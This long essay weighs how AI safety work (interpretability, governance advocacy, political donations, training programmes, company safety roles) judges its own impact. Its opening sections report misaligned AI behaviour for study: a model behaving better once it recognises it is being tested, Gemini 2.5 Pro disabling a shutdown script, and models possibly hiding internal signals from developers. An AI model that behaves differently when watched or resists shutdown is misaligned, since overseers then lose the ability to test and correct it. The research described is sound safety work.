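The team relies heavily on an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, it became less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This method needed only one pair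 of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

Nanda's own team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model had been solving maths problems when it learned that the machine would shut down before it finished them. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They ended the investigation without using any of their more advanced tools.

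This supports Segerie's claim that simple methods are often enough. It also suggests a theory of impact that isn't explicit in the 2022 list. Nanda wants his team to tell decision-makers when a demonstration looks alarming but isn't, so that they will believe the team's warnings about real dangers.

### What critics of the change say

Ngo raised a similar objection to the one he had raised with Segerie. He expected thinking about theories of impact and about work that would pay off within ten years to steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. He added that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations seemed robustly good to him, but that he was confused about whether most other work in AI safety even had a positive effect.

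Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. He put at least a 10% chance on almost any part of AI safety making things worse, including scientific work, though he thought scientific work was somewhat less likely to backfire. Another commenter noted that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

The Sonnet 4.5 example fits poorly with DeepMind's side of this argument, because it didn't begin with a proxy task. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey's team started by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. DeepMind replies that his team has unusually good judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, where there is plenty to find. Most researchers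 have neither advantage, so they may need stricter rules.

David Bau, whose group had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, made the case for curiosity at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice, which by 1600 was a practical business that made spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that could spot distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see. A reader objected in the comments that Galileo had been thinking about the big scientific questions for years and expected the telescope to shed light on them. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say that Galileo had no practical application in mind but did have a good idea of which question his observations might answer. Having such a question in mind is a weaker requirement than having a theory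 of impact, but it still rules out many projects.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) objects more directly to giving up on full understanding, because a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning and future AI will probably look very different from today's models. Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback, since researchers can delete everything outside the part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group does this in small models trained to be easy to understand, and nobody has yet shown that the method extends to the models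 companies sell.

A commenter on Gao's essay thought that full understanding was impossible, since a capable AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Another defended the goal, arguing that simple methods may eventually stop being useful because developers who use a simple internal signal to correct a model encourage it to hide whatever produces the signal.

Even people who like the new approach worry about its measurements. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly endorses the approach but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it is likely to drift from the real goal. DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching only models that openly write about lying, and still miss real deception. More fundamentally, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work judged by metrics crowds out work that aims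 at understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic camp with grounding its work in real behaviour but argues that both camps miss something.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one long-standing sceptic thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, since most people do it quietly. But the sceptic also called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said the field had followed ambitious interpretability for years partly because it worshipped a few supposed geniuses. If so, the approach's popularity was weak evidence that it would work.

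### How the arguments have held up in audits

Of the arguments on the 2022 list, the Sonnet 4.5 audit best supports the one about looking for deception with a limited understanding of the model. Lindsey's team didn't know in detail how Sonnet recognised a test, but they knew enough to show that a score of 0% was misleading. Segerie had expected behavioural tests to make interpretability unnecessary, but in this audit the behavioural test had stopped working and a simple intervention inside the model partly repaired it.

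Subtracting the direction may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour in the 8% figure, because the direction might have contained more than the idea of being in a test. DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 anyway. The work gave the company better evidence about the model, but it isn't clear that anyone made a different decision because of it. The evaluation engineer also found decisions the hardest step to influence.

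Nanda's team also contributed to a safety report by reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. It found some signs that the model recognised tests, along with odd expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". Checking a model during training is another item on the list, and this was a modest version of it, though the researchers did it by reading text.

These cases provide little evidence about the other two chains. Steering one model doesn't show how a larger one will behave, and a company auditing its own model doesn't test whether rivals would trust each other's audits.

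This kind of work was still needed in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for example, may have suspected that the UK government's tests were simulations, which is the problem Lindsey's team had worked on. An outside tester could try the same remedy only with access to the model's activations.

Nanda had also predicted that a company would catch a model doing something alarming and need a rigorous explanation of why. METR and Redwood Research tried to provide one when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their investigation counts as interpretability under DeepMind's new, broader definition, but it is very different from reverse-engineering a network.

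## Governance researchers and advocates

People who work on AI governance try to change the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how AI develops. Some do research, and others are advocates who try to persuade legislators and voters. They can't test the effect of their work the way an interpretability researcher can test the effect of changing one part of a model, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without a particular report.

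### Reports and the people who write them

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who then ran the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, describes two ways that research might help. In the "product model", research helps by answering a question that policymakers face and getting the written answer to them. In the "field-building model", research also produces experts. Someone who spends three years studying chip exports, for example, learns how the industry works and gets to know officials. When an unforeseen decision comes up, those officials can call an expert they know, even if they never read the report. Dafoe thinks the product model misses a lot of the value of research.

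The two models predict different things. Suppose a researcher writes 60 pages on whether AI companies should have to report accidents. If the product model is right, she should be able to trace her influence. A bill might use her definition of an accident, and the staff who drafted it might remember where they got it. She can check by comparing drafts from before and after her briefing, or by asking the staff. Under this model, her report is worth very little if it comes out a month after the vote.

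In the field-building model, the work could succeed even if most reports went unread. A funder would look at where the researchers are five years later and whom officials called after a surprise like the Hugging Face attack. It is harder to find out whether the officials made better decisions than they would have made if they had called someone else.

This model is easy to abuse, because anyone can describe an ignored report as training for its author. Someone who relies on it should say in advance what would count as failure, such as nobody from a team of ten advising a government or a company after five years. Under this model, a slightly less important question might be the better choice if it gets a junior researcher into regular contact with a ministry.

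### Are proposals or political support scarcer?

In 2023, someone suggested that Richard Ngo add raising public awareness to his career advice, arguing that governance ideas were stuck for lack of public support. Ngo disagreed. He thought the main thing missing was good concrete proposals, and that public support would grow by default as companies released more powerful systems.

Another commenter wanted more of both but favoured raising awareness, partly because few people were doing it and partly because of the regulation the commenter thought necessary. A duty to report accidents might pass without much public attention, while a ban on superintelligence certainly wouldn't. People who agree about the state of politics can therefore disagree about what is scarce if they want different laws.

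Ngo's prediction about public opinion has held up fairly well. In an exit poll at the US midterm elections of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The article links the worry to AI-enabled hacks, which fits Ngo's account, but also to anger about data centres. The shift in opinion also didn't happen entirely "by default", since Public First, a political group funded partly by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million promoting candidates who want stricter regulation.

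If the support now exists, proposals may be scarcer than they were in 2023. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) quote Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants his party to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Someone still has to write a bill that would provide that protection.

A series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the best-developed case for the other side, based partly on a headcount. The author used websites and some information from LinkedIn to sort the staff of organisations working on US AI governance by job title. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement counted as advocates. The author split managers and support staff between the two groups. The total was the equivalent of 202.5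 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

The count leaves out government employees, most professors, full-time students, technical researchers, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who thinks companies should be left alone. It also leaves out the author's own ten-person advocacy group, which most of the field's funders had declined to support. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 to 1. Adding the 64 researchers the author lists at three British organisations would instead raise it to 4.8 to 1. The author also allows for researchers who do some advocacy. If they all spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professionals, the ratio would still be nearly 3 to 1. Outsiders can't check the individual classifications because the list is private, but it seems safe to say that researchers outnumbered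 advocates by a wide margin.

One author concludes that many researchers should become advocates, arguing that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. Similarly, a surveyor who is very useful to a thousand builders would be nearly useless to a single builder, who can put up only a couple of houses a year however good the plan is. Much governance research is also several steps removed from any law.

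Whether the ratio supports this conclusion depends on how much each kind of work matters. Suppose, as a rough model, that progress is proportional to Aᵃ × Rᵇ, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and a and b measure how much progress responds to each. Then:

value of one more advocate / value of one more researcher = (a / b) × (R / A)

If R / A is 3.6 and progress responds equally strongly to research and advocacy (a = b), another advocate adds 3.6 times as much as another researcher. If progress responds four times as strongly to research, another advocate adds only 0.9 times as much, so another researcher is slightly more valuable. Ngo could accept every number in the count and still argue that progress responds this much more strongly to research.

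The surveyor comparison also depends on each piece of research serving one small team. A surveyor's plan is good for one plot of land, but legislators in fifty states can copy the same well-drafted bill. The author says that good advocates tend to be extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and that such people are uncommon among researchers, which is a reason to hire different people rather than retrain researchers.

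The series also proposes a test that doesn't depend on the ratio. Researchers who believe they influence policy should ask which officials they talked to this month, and whether any promised to do something differently. This is a good test of the product model. It is less fair to someone building expertise for a decision ten years away, although even that person should probably have met an official by now.

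### What a donation to one candidate was worth

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former software engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety. In October 2025, he announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. The same day, Eric Neyman published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), which estimates how much a donation would reduce existential risk. Unusually, it gives a number for every step. In a comment on *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, someone who approaches these questions as a grantmaker would describes Neyman's post as a go-to example of the concreteness they want from others.

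The district is safely Democratic, so only the party's primary mattered. More money changes the result only if Bores would otherwise narrowly lose, so Neyman starts with the chance of that.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.45% chance of losing by less than one percentage point; about 90,000 voters | 1.6% |
| Cost of 1,000 more votes | $300 per vote | $300,000 |
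| Cost of raising his chance of winning by one percentage point | $300,000 divided by 1.6 | About $190,000 |
| The same, for money given on launch day | 2.5 times as valuable as money given in 2026 | About $75,000 |
| The same, allowing for a reaction from opponents | 10% less effective | About $85,000 |

The 1.45% comes from a statistical model, but Neyman also gives a simpler calculation. If the winning margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, there is a 1 in 30 chance that it is below one point. Bores then has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two and, if he is, a one-half chance of being the one who loses. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. The $300 is a rule of thumb of $100 per vote, tripled because the race would be expensive, and he admits he has no good source for it. Early money counts for more because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates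 who look able to win.

The rest of the estimate concerns what happens if Bores wins. Neyman thinks existential risk would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government's decisions on AI are generally wise or unwise. He attributes 10% of that to Congress, guesses that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubles the result because Bores might do as much good in other roles, such as a cabinet post:

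0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

An $85,000 donation reduces existential risk by 1 in 500,000. At the same rate, one person giving the legal maximum of $7,000 reduces it by about 1 in 6 million.

Neyman also guesses that $8.5 million, the value of Bores's election at the launch-day rate, could create about ten careers in AI governance, which he thinks would probably do substantially less good than electing Bores. That December, he rated donations to Bores about 25 times as good as those to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times for someone who cares only about preventing an AI takeover.

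Governance researchers had a particular reason to hesitate before donating to Bores, because political donations are public and a future administration might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. Neyman reckoned that a governance researcher should donate only if her chance of wanting a federal job, multiplied by the ratio of the good she would do in it to the good Bores would do in Congress, is below 1%. If the chance is 40% (an invented figure) and the ratio is 2%, the product is 0.8%, so the decision is close.

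*Epistemic spot check*, by another forum member, rebuilds the first half of the model with ranges in place of single numbers. The cost per vote matters most by far, because the writer's upper-quartile estimate is ten times the lower-quartile one. Neyman had given even odds that one percentage point cost between $40,000 and $170,000, while the rebuilt model gives a range of $36,000 to $380,000. The writer thought another five to ten hours of research could narrow this range, but the research might also show that money matters less than either of them assumed. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* discusses a congressional candidate who lost despite $13 million of spending, and quotes a commenter who says political scientists are generally sceptical about the effect of donations.

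The second half is even less certain, and the rebuilt model stops at the election. If each of the four numbers behind the 1 in 5,000 is typically off by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 9. The true figure could then easily be 1 in 600 or 1 in 45,000, and better data on campaign advertising wouldn't narrow that range.

In November 2025, after the estimate came out, Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, named Bores its main target. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published in April 2026, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, partly because the attacks had brought Bores sympathetic press coverage. The original model had treated opposition spending only as a disadvantage.

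Donations had nevertheless become less valuable. A gift of $3,500 now raised Bores's chances of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 on launch day. The launch-day bonus was gone, and the race had attracted so much money that each extra dollar did less, which cut the value of a donation by a further factor of about 2.5. The race had also tightened, which raised the value by a factor of 1.5. Neyman now expected $3,500 to win about five votes, or one vote per $700.

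Bores lost in June. When the race was called, he had 35% of the vote and Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, had 39%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). If about 90,000 people voted, the gap was roughly 3,600 votes. Closing it at $700 per vote would have cost about $2.5 million, far more than a few extra donors could have given. But a candidate with a 30% chance usually loses, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the forecast was good, and no evidence about the 1 in 5,000 figure.

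Who won matters more for the estimate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The 2% improvement in Congress has to be measured against whoever would otherwise hold the seat, so it would be smaller if that rival voted the same way on AI. Neyman could reply that he was paying for a champion who would spend political capital on the issue, which a co-sponsor doesn't have to do.

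Advocates can't learn much from their win rates either. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won in 2026, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills. Neyman had rated his campaign the next-best use of a donation.

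### Who gets credit for the RAISE Act

The bill that the New York legislature passed in 2025 covered developers who spend more than $100 million training a model. It required them to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state, and it barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring a hundred people or doing a billion dollars of damage. The governor signed a weakened version that December. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes the law as requiring companies to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches.

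Our Revolution's *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12* credits Bores with "writing and passing" the bill. He does seem to have been important to its passage. Bills in New York get a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers allow it, and technology companies were lobbying hard against this one. Neyman says Bores used up a great deal of goodwill with the leaders to get it through.

But Bores made AI safety his priority only after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill of Wiener's. Judging SB 1047 only by whether it became law would miss that it may have led to New York's RAISE Act. Companies and evaluators had also been developing safety plans for years before New York required them. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the state senate. While it awaited the governor's signature, Gounardes and Bores (2025) pointed out in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act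 is Feasible and Necessary* that OpenAI, Microsoft and dozens of other developers had just signed up to a European code of practice, which undercut the claim that such rules were unworkable. The people who negotiated that code in Brussels could therefore claim some of the credit for the New York law too.

Measuring counterfactual impact gives odd results here. Suppose the law needed someone to draft it, a determined sponsor and a governor willing to sign it. Each of the three can truthfully say that the law wouldn't exist without them, so a funder who adds up their claims will count three laws instead of one. But suppose another legislator would have fought for the bill if Bores hadn't. Then neither legislator made a difference individually, although the law needed one of them.

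One solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each person's share of the credit is the fraction of all possible orders, with contributors joining one at a time, in which their arrival makes the law possible. Three indispensable people get a third each. With the spare legislator, the drafter and the governor get 5/12 each and the two legislators get 1/12 each. The shares always add up to one law, which is useful to a funder comparing past grants. A legislator deciding whether to spend next year on a bill should still ask what would happen if she didn't.

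Both methods require knowing who was replaceable, and nobody could observe what would have happened in New York without Bores. The best evidence would be old drafts and interviews with the staff who wrote them and the leaders who allowed the vote. The interviews might also help decide between Dafoe's models. Neyman talked to several AI policy experts who had worked with Bores and were impressed by his grasp of the details. If they were already experts when a veto in another state suddenly gave him a reason to call them, the case roughly fits the field-building model. If he mainly needed a definition from a paper, the product model fits better.

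All this credit is for getting a law passed, which doesn't by itself lower the risk. The law may hardly change what a company does if it already publishes a safety plan. Incident reports help only if someone in the state government can tell a serious one from a trivial one and has the power to respond.

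## Training programmes counting their results

Training programmes are a large part of field-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting people who will work on AI safety. In Dafoe's field-building model, governance research does good partly by producing experts. Training programmes try to produce experts directly.

The usual case for training programmes is the multiplier argument, that an hour spent training others may enable many hours of direct work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, far more than seven people could contribute by doing the work themselves. But the 10% is an assumption,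 and at 2% the courses would account for about 20 careers, which is still good for seven people but much less remarkable.

### The multiplier as a calculation

A programme's benefit is roughly:

N × e × (1 − c) × V

N is the number of participants, e is the share who enter the field, c is the share of those entrants who would have entered anyway, and V is the value of an average entrant's work, in years of useful work.

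BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* has enough detail for a worked example. BlueDot offered places to 342 people, at a cost of about £440 each, and judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. It later looked everyone up online, sent a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety roughly full time. That is a gain of 105 people, so e is 105/342, or about 0.31.

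Of the 105 people, 85 already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in AI safety without the course. If the course gets credit for exactly those 20, c is 85/105, or 0.81, and each extra person cost about £7,500. If it gets credit for all 105, each cost about £1,400.

BlueDot's figure of 20 could be too high or too low. Someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 might have become interested anyway when ChatGPT came out that November. But some of the 85 might have wanted to enter the field and failed.

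V is even harder to estimate. Sam Holton, who assessed a different programme, assumed for one comparison that a new researcher does ten years' worth of research, after adjusting for quality and discounting later years. He noted that the figure depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. The table shows how the estimate for BlueDot's course changes across a plausible range for each term. The ranges are invented, except for the number of participants.

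| Term | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 342 | 342 | 1 |
| Share who enter the field | 0.28 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Share of entrants who are there because of the course | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Useful years of work per entrant | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The total ranges from about 5 to about 465 years of useful work, and nearly all of that range comes from the last two rows. The course cost around £150,000, which might have paid two researchers for a year. The multiplier is therefore between about 2 and 230, or negative if the entrants' work does harm.

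The formula leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway, but later. If the course brought the other 85 in six months sooner on average, it added about 42 years of work, which could be most of the benefit.

BlueDot's figure of 20 extra careers also leaves out the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters raises this problem in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes. If the runner-up for each job would have done it 80% as well, the 20 careers add only as much as 4 would, though the runners-up may go on to do other useful work.

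How good the runner-up is probably depends on the job. 80,000 Hours thinks there is often a big gap between the best candidate and the next one, especially for senior roles. But Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, in a field that is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. With that many junior researchers to choose from, an employer's second choice is presumably good too.

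According to 80,000 Hours, when the funder Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the main influences on their path into the field. But the funder found some of these people through field-building organisations, and it didn't survey people who had taken a course and then gone into other work. A course may also have greatly influenced someone who would have ended up in the same job without it.

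### What MATS and BlueDot publish

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. MATS says it has trained more than 500 researchers, and that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. It also says that 10% of that group have co-founded AI safety start-ups, though the two figures may overlap. In a fundraising appeal, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, says participants in one recent round rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average.

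The programme's 2024 report on alumni of its first four rounds is more informative, because MATS describes the survey behind it. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

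MATS also asked alumni what would have happened without the programme, and 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose each answer, and "possibly" might mean a one-in-ten chance. Another 10% said the programme had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Thomas-Walters points instead to the 30% of alumni who said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field on their own. She suspects that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training. She may be right, but people might also be willing to come unpaid because they expect the programme to make a large difference to them.

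MATS ran another alumni survey in 2025 and received 123 responses. An analysis of the MATS results treats them as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. When Kidd responded to the audit in 2026, he still relied on the older report and said an update was coming.

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, a claim that is harder to check than its analysis of the 2022 course. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates behind the percentage and no explanation of how BlueDot calculated it. The number of alumni working in the field is also unclear. 80,000 Hours counted nearly 1,000 out of 7,000, or about 14%, while BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course page says only "100s" out of more than 10,000.

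Programmes tend to know most about the things that tell them least about risk:

| What a programme can count | Example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | BlueDot went from 400 in 2022 to over 10,000 in 2026 | Whether they learned anything |
| Work completed | Half the participants in one BlueDot course finished a project | Whether they ever use what they learned |
| Jobs in the field | 80% of earlier MATS alumni | Whether they, or someone as good, would have been there anyway |
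| Entrants the programme caused | About 20 from BlueDot's 2022 course | Whether their work lowers the risk |

The participant numbers come from BlueDot Impact's own account of its history, and the project figure comes from Jones (2024), *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. Jones also reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, slightly fewer than in the previous course, and suspects that an extra week put people off. This information is useful for planning the next course but not for deciding whether the course should exist.

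MATS and BlueDot are typical. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort started. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. But Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment for a firm, disclose that the firm's directors had attended the camp, though Holton worked independently.

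Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had a stronger reason to commission an assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The evidence may therefore be better than it looks from outside, but unpublished investigations don't help other funders, or applicants deciding whether to spend three months at MATS.

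### How a full programme can fail

People who advise new AI safety projects sometimes use a rough formula:

Impact = adoption × effectiveness

Adoption is whether anyone uses what a project offers, and effectiveness is how much the risk falls each time someone does. A training programme with a long waiting list has high adoption. But if its effectiveness is close to zero, it is a hidden failure, and doubling the number of places will barely reduce the risk.

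The same advisers attribute failure to choosing the wrong problem, choosing the wrong solution, or carrying out a good solution badly. If a programme trained 60 junior interpretability researchers a year when the field needed people to manage them instead, it would be working on the wrong problem, however good the training. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* makes much the same complaint about most existing programmes. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds.

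If the programme noticed this and switched to training managers, it could still pick the wrong solution, such as a 12-week course for recent graduates when the job requires years of experience. It could also recruit the right people and design the right course, but assign them mentors who are too busy to help. MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience.

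Participants will notice if a mentor cancels every meeting, but they are much less likely to realise that the field doesn't need more people like them, at least until they start applying for jobs. Even if they all get jobs, that doesn't show whether their work is useful.

A business usually finds out that its product is useless when customers stop paying for it. MATS fellows pay nothing. MATS gives each of them a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and also covers housing, meals and travel, so a long queue of applicants shows that the offer is attractive to people starting research careers. Everyone else would benefit from lower existential risk, but they don't pay for the programme and can't tell whether it worked. Funders pay on their behalf, but mostly see the same placement rates as everybody else.

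### Objections from people who run programmes

Writing down a theory of impact won't help a programme that puts it in a grant application and never looks at it again. MATS asked its alumni for their theories of change as part of a question about career plans, and told them to spend less than five minutes on it. One person replied that taking neural networks apart would get interpretability properly started, which would do the same for agent foundations, which would then do the same for alignment research. This is fine for a five-minute answer, but a career plan also needs some idea of what to do if the first step doesn't work.

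One commenter on the audit thought young programmes shouldn't worry about measuring whether they work, and should instead choose a short-term performance measure, hire a talented product manager and improve the measure as fast as possible. This is good advice for increasing adoption, but it also makes it easy for a programme to fail without anyone noticing. A theory of impact is harder to ignore if the programme states in advance what would count as failure, such as fewer than ten of 60 trained managers managing anybody after eighteen months.

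Kidd's main worry is that an evaluation of MATS may be finished too late to use. He thinks that AGI may be only a few years away, that every cohort matters, and that the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

But having so little time also weakens the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher spends a year on training that brings four extra people into the field. Each is half as productive as she is and starts work eighteen months after the training began. Over ten years, they do the equivalent of 17 years of her work. Over two years, they do the equivalent of one year, which only replaces the year she gave up. If the important decisions are less than two years away, she should have stuck to research. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has more reason than most to check whether a programme gets its participants into useful jobs quickly.

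Some graduates also go on to make AI more capable. In the 2024 survey, one MATS respondent (1.4%) described their work this way. MATS later named two more who had answered too late to be counted. Two of the three did pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, at Anthropic. The true share could be higher, since people who have left safety work have less reason to fill in a safety programme's survey.

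A programme can do harm overall even if only a small share of the people it brings in speed up dangerous AI. If 5% do so and the other 95% do useful safety work, the programme does net harm when the 5% each do, on average, more than 19 times as much harm as the others each do good. This is possible because one exceptional engineer at a frontier AI company could matter far more than an average graduate. But that engineer might have joined the company without the programme.

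80,000 Hours accepts that field-building can backfire but thinks this is much rarer than success, partly because people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. That offers little protection here, because a job advancing AI capabilities may suit a graduate perfectly. It can also be unclear which jobs are harmful. Kidd notes that people in the field seriously disagree about whether RLHF, which trains models using people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. One MATS alumnus wrote that the programme had probably led them into technical research, and that they were less than 70% sure this was good.

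### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Most programmes in the audit could find out much more from records they already have. They score applicants, turn most of them down and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the cut-off with applicants just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. If a programme accepts everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants who scored 69 are probably about as good as those who scored 71. A large difference in their later careers is then probably due to the programme. She would count how many in each group work full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, which is mostly visible on LinkedIn.

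Suppose that 24 of 30 people who narrowly got in now work in the field, as do 18 of 30 who narrowly missed out. The programme can truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate, but it has raised the rate by only 20 percentage points. Even that estimate is uncertain because the groups are so small, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +43 points. If ten programmes pooled similar results, the interval would narrow to about 13 to 27 points, which is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to do the study together.

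Some applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS will have joined a similar programme instead. Comparing them with the people MATS accepted would then mostly measure how much better MATS is than the next fellowship, so a disappointing result wouldn't mean that fellowships in general are useless.

The method also misses the strongest applicants, who are well above the cut-off. Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, expects that the best three people in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, has said it wouldn't exist without MATS. If he's right, a comparison of borderline applicants would leave out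 one of MATS's biggest results.

One commenter suggested that MATS choose randomly among its best candidates for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are unpaid, choose their own fellows, and want to spend their time only on the strongest. Studying past applicants avoids this problem, but programmes would need to publicly commit to outcome measures beforehand so that they couldn't pick a flattering one later.

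To learn whether graduates are effective, as well as whether they enter the field, somebody would have to judge their work. Outside reviewers could read research by accepted and rejected applicants, without knowing who had been accepted, and say which company or government could use it and for what. Kidd has similarly suggested having a panel of experts rate fellows' final projects. The reviewers would sometimes disagree about what lowers the risk, but they could at least identify work that none of them could imagine anyone using. To assess the effect of a graduate taking a job, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final shortlist and what the managers would have done if the graduate hadn't applied.

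She found no AI safety programme that had published a near-miss comparison. The closest study she knew of in effective altruism was a 2024 one by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared changes among EAGx conference attendees with changes in a comparison group. Outside the field, researchers have used near-miss comparisons to study early-career science grants. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good now also aims to follow up the applicants it rejects from its next cohort.

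## Safety staff at frontier AI companies

Someone who takes a safety job at a frontier AI company works for the people building the systems she worries about. Even if she does the job well and the company adopts all her work, she could leave the world in more danger than if she had not joined. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It thinks some jobs at these companies are among the best for reducing catastrophic risk, but that the overwhelming majority probably speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

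### Getting a safety change into Gemini

Rohin Shah told Wiblin that the safety teams inside these companies probably have more influence than anyone else on which technical safeguards AI systems really get. His account of his own team's work at Google DeepMind amounts to this chain:

1. A future version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, might have goals that nobody intended.
2. The safety team knows of a measure that would help, such as monitoring what the model does inside the company.
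3. Somebody works out exactly what has to change and shows that the change won't damage anything else.
4. The teams that build Gemini accept it.
5. The measure catches or prevents the misbehaviour when it matters.

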